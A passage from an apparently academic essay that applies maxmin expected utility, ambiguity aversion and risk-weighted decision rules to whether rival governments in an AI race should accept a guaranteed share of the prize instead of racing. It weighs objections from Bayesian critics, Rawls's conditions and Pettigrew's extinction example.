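Both sides can be pessimistic in this way while holding the same set of priors. Fearon argues that fully rational opponents with the same information should agree on the odds, so mutual optimism must come from private information. But two maxmin actors could agree that the first side's chance of winning a war is somewhere between 40% and 60%, and each would still judge the war by its own worst case. For the first side, that is a 40% chance of winning. For the second, it is the first side having a 60% chance, which also leaves the second with 40%.

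In an AI race, the risk of catastrophe takes the place of the $20 cost. Suppose utility is linear, and losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing. If the chance of catastrophe is 17.5% and each side is equally likely to win otherwise, each would demand about 41% of the prize not to race. If each thought the chance of catastrophe could be as high as 30%, and its own chance of winning otherwise as low as 40%, it would accept 28%. That would leave 44% of the prize to bargain over, instead of 17.5%.

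Ambiguity doesn't guarantee a deal, however. In Fearon's example, two sides that each put their chance of winning between 75% and 95% would each demand at least $55. *Ambiguity causes conflict* uses "ambiguity" to mean vague promises, and argues that they often produce this kind of disagreement because each side can interpret them in its own favour. Before the First World War, Britain avoided a clear promise to defend France. German leaders concluded that Britain would probably stay out, while the French expected help. A set of priors makes agreement easier only if both sides take the unfavourable interpretations seriously.

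A deal that both sides prefer may still fail if one of them will later have reason to break it. Fearon calls this a commitment problem, and Powell (2006) finds that large, rapid shifts in power can cause bargaining to break down for this reason. A sudden advance in AI could produce such a shift.

### When no transfer guarantees peace

Taylor (2024), in *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty*, models a government that offers a rebel group part of a country's resources. After the offer, a random shock makes the rebels stronger or weaker, and both sides see the result. Either side can then accept the division or start a war, but they cannot renegotiate. War destroys some of the resources, leaving the winner with a fraction α of the total.

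A transfer guarantees peace if both sides would accept it whatever the shock turned out to be. Each side must therefore receive at least α times its highest possible chance of winning. Taylor proves that if α is at least one half, no transfer can guarantee peace once uncertainty exceeds a certain level.

Suppose the sides start out equal and α is 0.7. If the shock could raise either side's chance of winning to 60%, each must receive at least 42% of the resources, so an equal split guarantees peace. If it could raise either side's chance to 80%, each must receive at least 56%, which is impossible. Peace can be guaranteed only if the shock could not raise either side's chance above about 71%. The limit on uncertainty is strictest when the sides are evenly matched, because either could then realistically become the stronger one.

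This is compatible with the idea that pessimism helps bargaining, because uncertainty makes a deal easier to sign before the shock but harder to keep after it. Suppose that either side's chance of winning could end up anywhere between 20% and 80%. Before the shock, a maxmin actor focuses on the 20% and would sign for as little as 14% of the resources. After the shock, the stronger side knows that its chance is 80% and will fight unless it has at least 56%.

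An AI agreement could face this problem if one side made an unexpected breakthrough after signing. With linear utility and nothing for the loser, a 30% chance of catastrophe has the same effect as a war that destroys 30% of the resources. Taylor's groups are also indifferent to risk, but diminishing marginal utility would make a deal considerably more durable. If half of the total gives a side 93% of the utility of having it all, even a side certain to win any race that didn't end in catastrophe should keep the agreement when the chance of catastrophe is above about 7%.

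Taylor also finds that a government may risk war even when a peaceful transfer is available. When uncertainty about the rebels' strength is low, the government pays enough to satisfy them at their strongest, because avoiding war preserves resources it can keep. Beyond a certain level of uncertainty, this becomes too expensive, so the government offers less and gambles that the rebels will turn out to be weak.

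Letting the sides renegotiate after a surprise would help, as would monitoring that reduced the uncertainty. But one side may want monitoring less than the other. In Taylor's model, the government gains from reducing uncertainty, while the rebels can gain from increasing it, because the government must then offer more to be sure of peace. A lagging AI developer might likewise get better terms by keeping its rival unsure of what it could do.

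## Whether the worst prior should decide

The argument so far gives an actor reason to take the share only if the actor accepts the maxmin rule. Part of the case for the rule is that the evidence does not single out one prior. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, argue that someone without enough information can only choose a prior arbitrarily, and that it is more rational to admit this than to pretend otherwise. A government that valued the race at 0.491 by taking the midpoint of each range would have no good reason to prefer that figure to 0.44 or 0.54. This supports using a set of priors, but not judging the race by the worst one.

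A further reason for caution is that a government gets only one race. *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak 2019) compares a coin flip that pays $10 or nothing with a guaranteed $4. A cautious person might prefer the $4 once, but over a long series almost everyone should take the flips, because they are nearly certain to average about $5. With only one race, a government can't rely on later wins to make up for a loss, or learn the true odds from earlier results. The permanence of conquest or catastrophe is a weaker reason for caution, because the low utilities of those outcomes should already reflect it.

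The actor may also have little to gain above the share if AI makes everyone very rich.

### Rawls's conditions

These reasons resemble the conditions under which Rawls defended a stricter rule, maximin, which compares only worst outcomes, as Wald's criterion does. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls accepted that maximin is usually a poor guide, but thought it plausible when three conditions hold:

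1. The person choosing has reason to distrust any estimate of the probabilities.
2. The person cares very little about gains above the minimum that the rule guarantees.
3. The other options have outcomes that the person could hardly accept.

In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner based a "core precautionary principle" on these conditions. It recommends maximin when all three hold and the outcomes considered are realistic. Gardiner argued that climate change is such a case.

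The race partly meets the condition about probabilities. Estimates of the probability of catastrophe vary enormously, but the actor can still rule out some odds. Maxmin expected utility fits better here than Rawls's rule, because it lets the actor exclude priors that conflict with the evidence.

The condition about gains is harder to meet. With a share worth 0.45, winning the race would add 0.55, which is more than the actor would lose in a catastrophe, so the actor does not care "very little" about victory. A share of half the total wealth, worth 0.93 on the logarithmic scale, comes much closer to meeting the condition, but the actor doesn't need a special rule to accept it.

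The condition and the rule are useful together when the actor can't rule out being almost certain to win. Suppose the range for q, the chance of catastrophe, extends down to 1%, and the range for w, the chance of victory otherwise, extends up to 95%. The race is then worth between 0.322 and about 0.945. By taking a share worth 0.93, the actor gives up at most 0.015 in expected utility and might avoid a loss of about 0.61. Rawls's reasoning supports the maxmin choice well here, but it gives much less support to taking a share worth 0.45.

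The race clearly has outcomes that most people could hardly accept, but the agreement might have them too. If both could end in catastrophe, they have the same worst outcome and Rawls's rule ranks them equally. Maxmin expected utility can still rank the agreement higher if catastrophe is less likely under it.

Gardiner's requirement that outcomes be realistic would exclude far-fetched disasters, but someone has to decide which ones are far-fetched. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) also disputes that the principle captures our intuitions about central cases. It argues that a handful of practices from navigation capture those intuitions better, and that nobody can rank such practices as stronger or weaker forms of precaution. The race raises a similar problem, since its supporters can describe racing as a precaution against conquest.

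### How much one prior can decide

Suppose 99 advisers value the race at 0.6 and one values it at 0.2. An actor who takes all 100 priors seriously and follows the maxmin rule would value the race at 0.2 and accept a guaranteed share worth 0.25, which 99 of the advisers would consider a very bad deal.

One reply is that the actor should not have included the odd prior. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* compares deciding what counts as hard evidence to choosing a significance level in statistics, which is also partly a matter of judgement. But relying on judgement gives the actor a lot of freedom to reach the conclusion it prefers.

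A better reply is that the argument can survive a less extreme rule. Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, uses a rule called α-maximin, which gives a weight of α to an option's upper value and 1 − α to its lower value. In the running example, the race is then worth

(1 − α) × 0.322 + α × 0.694.

The actor should accept a share worth 0.45 as long as α is below about 34%, so the argument for accepting it doesn't depend on the worst prior alone. For a share worth 0.35, α would have to be below about 8%, so the argument depends more on extreme caution as the share's value falls.

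The maxmin rule also treats a barely credible prior the same as a well-supported one. The larger family of rules that includes multiplier preferences can avoid this by adding a penalty to an option's expected utility under each prior, larger for less plausible priors, and then taking the lowest total. A share worth 0.45 is still better than the race if the penalty on the worst prior is below 0.128. So someone who finds a 30% chance of catastrophe combined with a 40% chance of victory somewhat unlikely can still accept the share, but someone who finds it very unlikely may not.

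The objection that the rule leaves out how much the actor could gain by winning applies to Rawls's rule, but not to maxmin expected utility. In the running example, victory has a 28% chance even under the worst prior, so a more valuable victory makes the race more attractive. If victory were worth more than about 1.46 and the other utilities stayed the same, the maxmin actor would turn down a share worth 0.45 and race. A fair objection is that the value of victory is weighted only by the worst odds, even if much better odds are also credible.

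### The Bayesian objection

Bayesians hold that a rational actor always has a single prior, updates it as evidence arrives and maximises expected utility. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, defend this view by examining what happens when people who dislike ambiguity make a series of choices. They consider a choice irrational if the person would regret it after someone explained its implications without giving any new information.

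Their main example is an urn with 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the rest are red or yellow in unknown proportions. A maxmin bettor prefers a bet that pays $10 on black to one that pays $10 on red, because the chance of red might be zero. But if both bets also pay $10 on yellow, the bettor prefers the bet on red, because red and yellow together have a known chance of two thirds.

Now suppose a yellow ball pays on either bet, but the bettor will learn whether the ball is yellow before choosing between red and black. If it isn't yellow, updating every prior gives black a chance of at least one third, while red might have no chance. So the bettor, who planned to choose red, now prefers black.

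Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that every way of dealing with this reversal is embarrassing. A bettor who doesn't foresee it may pay a small fee for the original plan and end up with a bet that was available for free. A bettor who does foresee it may pay not to learn whether the ball is yellow. A bettor who keeps to the plan lets a prize that is no longer possible affect the choice between red and black. Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare this to letting money already spent affect a decision.

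The same thing could happen in a race. Suppose a government knows that it has a 50% chance of winning, that losing is worth 0 and that catastrophe is impossible. The race is worth 0.5, so the government prefers it to a share worth 0.45. An informant then offers to say which side would win, but the government knows only that the informant's accuracy is somewhere between 20% and 80%.

Whether the informant predicts victory or defeat, the government's chance of winning is now between 20% and 80%. A maxmin government therefore values the race at 0.2 and takes the share. Either prediction leads it to give up the race, which it had preferred, so it should be willing to pay not to hear the prediction. A Bayesian who thought the informant was right half the time would ignore the prediction.

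This is a serious objection, because a real race would produce many reports of doubtful reliability. A binding agreement would reduce the problem by leaving fewer later choices to reverse. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think it is odd for people to bind themselves only because they distrust their own future reasoning, but they accept that doing so makes sense when it influences an opponent, which an agreement to share wealth would also do.

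A 2009 special issue of *Economics and Philosophy* included a later version of the critique and several replies. Gilboa and colleagues reply that consistency isn't the only thing that matters. *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* describes rationality as a compromise between internal coherence and justification. A government that settled on 17.5% as the probability of catastrophe could make consistent choices, but it might be unable to explain to its citizens why it hadn't chosen 10% or 25%.

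Gilboa and colleagues also find Savage's axioms less compelling when the states are constructed for the analysis than when they arise naturally in the problem. The states in the race seem constructed, because each describes how a race would end if the actor entered one, so it is less obvious that the actor must have a single prior over them.

Nehring agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that existing theories of ambiguity aversion don't show that Ellsberg's choices are rational. But Nehring argues that rational choices under ambiguity should aim for robustness rather than avoid ambiguity. Such choices may then depend on context in ways that break the usual rules of consistency. On this view, a guaranteed share is attractive because it does reasonably well whichever prior is right.

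Galeazzi and Rich (2025) note in *The evolution of ambiguous beliefs* that later research has found conditions under which the reversals can't arise. Some of these conditions limit what the actor might learn. Al-Najjar and Weinstein had already objected to such limits, arguing that a theory of rational choice should cover whatever information a person receives.

### Evidence on whether ambiguity aversion is a mistake

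Al-Najjar and Weinstein suspect that people who prefer the known urn are misapplying a habit that is sensible in ordinary life, where someone who offers a bet often knows more about the odds or can change them. They cite an experiment by the economist Yoram Halevy that also tested whether people could combine the odds of a lottery whose prizes were themselves lotteries. Of the people who did this correctly, 96% were indifferent to ambiguity, and 95% of those who did not were averse to it.

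That is good evidence that confusion about probability explains many choices in the laboratory. It is weaker evidence about the race, because the test of combining odds used only lotteries with known probabilities, and someone who can multiply probabilities correctly might still have no idea what the probabilities in the race are.

The explanation also implies that some caution about a race is reasonable. Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that people should be wary when an opponent has better information or can influence the odds, though they would model this as a game rather than as a preference for caution. A rival in an AI race knows more about its own programme than the actor does, and can lower the actor's chance of winning through theft, sabotage or a secret project. There is less reason to expect the rival to know the true chance of catastrophe.

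An actor could therefore apply the maxmin rule only to its chance of winning, and that alone would lead it to prefer a share worth 0.45. A full model of the game might give the actor better odds than the worst in its range, since the rival's methods would have drawbacks and might fail.

Galeazzi and Rich ask, more practically, whether people with ambiguous beliefs do well. They simulated agents facing many different decisions and games, with payoffs that affected which types survived. The types included expected-utility maximisers, maxmin agents and agents that tried to minimise regret. Agents with ambiguous beliefs could survive, and they did better in games than when choosing alone. They could also do far better than expected-utility maximisers when the payoffs rewarded coordination.

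This finding is encouraging for the maxmin argument because a guaranteed share requires two rivals to coordinate. But the simulations measured success across many decisions, and an actor that could race only once might not get the average result.

### What a critic of maxmin can accept

In *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, Gilboa, Maccheroni, Marinacci and Schmeidler distinguish two kinds of rational choice. A choice is objectively rational if every prior supports it. When the priors rank two options differently, the actor can only aim for a subjectively rational choice, meaning that others can't convince the actor that the choice is wrong.

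An actor still has to choose when the priors disagree, and two further conditions lead to the maxmin rule. Consistency requires the actor to accept every objectively rational ranking. Caution applies when the actor compares an uncertain option with a constant one. Unless the uncertain option is at least as good under every prior, the actor must find the constant option at least as good. If the two rankings also satisfy some more standard axioms, Consistency and Caution hold exactly when one set of priors produces both rankings, the objective one by unanimity and the actor's full ranking by maxmin.

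The paper acknowledges that Caution is a demanding condition. Without it, an actor can satisfy Consistency by using any smaller subset of the original priors, even a single one. In the running example, a critic of maxmin can therefore accept Consistency and reject Caution.

If the share is worth more than 0.694, every Bayesian whose prior is in the set would prefer it to racing. Taking it is then objectively rational, so a critic who accepts the prior set and the utilities should take it too, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein's critique doesn't apply. Likewise, a supporter of maxmin should agree to race if the share is worth less than 0.322, because every such Bayesian would then prefer racing.

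Between those values, neither side can prove the other wrong from the set of priors alone. A critic's choice depends on their own prior, while the maxmin actor takes the share because of Caution. It is therefore too strong to say that an actor "should" take a share in this range, unless the actor already accepts Caution or has another reason to reject the more favourable priors.

Caution also applies only if the share is secure, because an agreement that might fail is not a constant option.

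### Risk and ambiguity in other choices about survival

Buchak's work on charitable giving shows that dislike of risk and dislike of ambiguity can favour different responses to the danger of extinction. In a simplified example, a disaster such as nuclear war is worth −100, the ordinary future 0 and an exceptionally good future 100. A donor can choose among three programmes:

- A steady programme slightly improves the ordinary future.
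- An insurance programme makes the disaster one percentage point less likely.
- A lottery programme makes the exceptionally good future one percentage point more likely.

Insurance, the steady programme and the lottery each add 1 to expected utility, so an expected-utility maximiser is indifferent among them. A donor who knows the odds but gives extra weight to bad outcomes prefers insurance, then the steady programme, then the lottery.

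Ambiguity changes the result. Suppose the insurance and lottery programmes might each change the odds by anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. Each is then worth between 0.5 and 1.5, so a maxmin donor values both at 0.5, even though one of them prevents a disaster, and prefers the steady programme. If the donor dislikes both risk and ambiguity, the choice between insurance and the steady programme depends on which dislike is stronger.

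This result applies to the maxmin argument, where the rule favours the share because its value is known and the race's is not, rather than because the share reduces the danger of catastrophe.

Buchak's treatment of risk offers another route to the share, one that works even when the odds are known. The rule starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the chance of getting at least that much. A risk-avoidant actor might use the square of the chance. Under the running example's middle prior, the actor has an 82.5% chance of doing at least as well as conquest and about a 45.4% chance of victory, so the race is worth

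0.825² × 0.1 + 0.454² × 0.9 ≈ 0.25.

This is lower than the maxmin value of 0.322, and the actor would readily take a share worth 0.45. But the calculation assumes that the utilities measure how good the outcomes are apart from any gamble. If 0.45 means that the actor is indifferent between the share and a known 45% chance of victory, as it did at the start of the example, the figure already includes the actor's dislike of risk. On the risk-weighted scale, the share is then worth 0.45², or about 0.20, conquest is worth 0.01, and the race is worth about 0.21, so the actor narrowly prefers to race.

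In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), Buchak argues that avoiding risk is a better basis for the precautionary principle than avoiding ambiguity. If so, the intuitions behind Gardiner's principle may support the guaranteed share without supporting the maxmin rule.

Buchak also proposes that when choosing for people whose attitudes to risk are unknown, as a government in a race would, we should give bad outcomes as much weight as the most cautious reasonable person would. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, finds this too strict, because even a one-in-a-million chance that someone would refuse the risk could decide the matter. Pettigrew would give extra weight to cautious people without always deferring to them. Either approach would count against racing, but both concern risk, not ambiguity.

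Caution of this kind can have very unwelcome results. In Pettigrew's main example, a donor can support a fund that makes extinction slightly less likely, support one that makes a painless extinction slightly more likely, or do nothing. Extinction within a century has a 1% chance, an extremely long and happy future has a one in 100,000 chance, and an equally long and miserable one has a one in 10 million chance. Almost all the remaining probability goes to a mediocre future. Making extinction less likely raises the probability of every other future in proportion.

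An expected-utility maximiser would try to prevent extinction, because the happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one. A risk-avoidant donor who raises chances to the power of 1.5, instead of squaring them, would be only fairly moderately cautious at known odds, valuing a 50% chance of 100 units the same as about 35 units for certain. But this donor's weight on the happy future falls to about one in 32 million, while the weight on the miserable one rises to about one in 6.7 million, so the donor should help to hasten extinction.

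Pettigrew doesn't endorse this conclusion and is unsure which assumption to give up. The result holds under large changes in the chance of extinction, but not if the happy future is several times as good as the miserable one is bad. Since all the probabilities are exact, the result concerns only risk and is not a direct objection to maxmin expected utility.

However, the maxmin rule can lead to the same conclusion. If the donor took seriously a prior on which the miserable future was twice as likely as the happy one, hastening extinction would again be the best option under that rule.

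Something similar happens in the race if the actor thinks conquest is worse than catastrophe. Suppose conquest is worth −1, perhaps because it would mean permanent tyranny, and the other utilities stay the same. The worst prior is now the one with the lowest chance of catastrophe, 5%, because catastrophe would prevent conquest. The race's lower value is −0.19, so the maxmin actor would prefer certain catastrophe, worth 0, to the race. An actor with the middle prior would value the race at about 0.08 and prefer it to certain catastrophe.

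A secure share would still be much better than either certain ruin or an uncertain race. But an actor that ranked certain ruin above the race should probably question both the maxmin rule and the value it gave to conquest.
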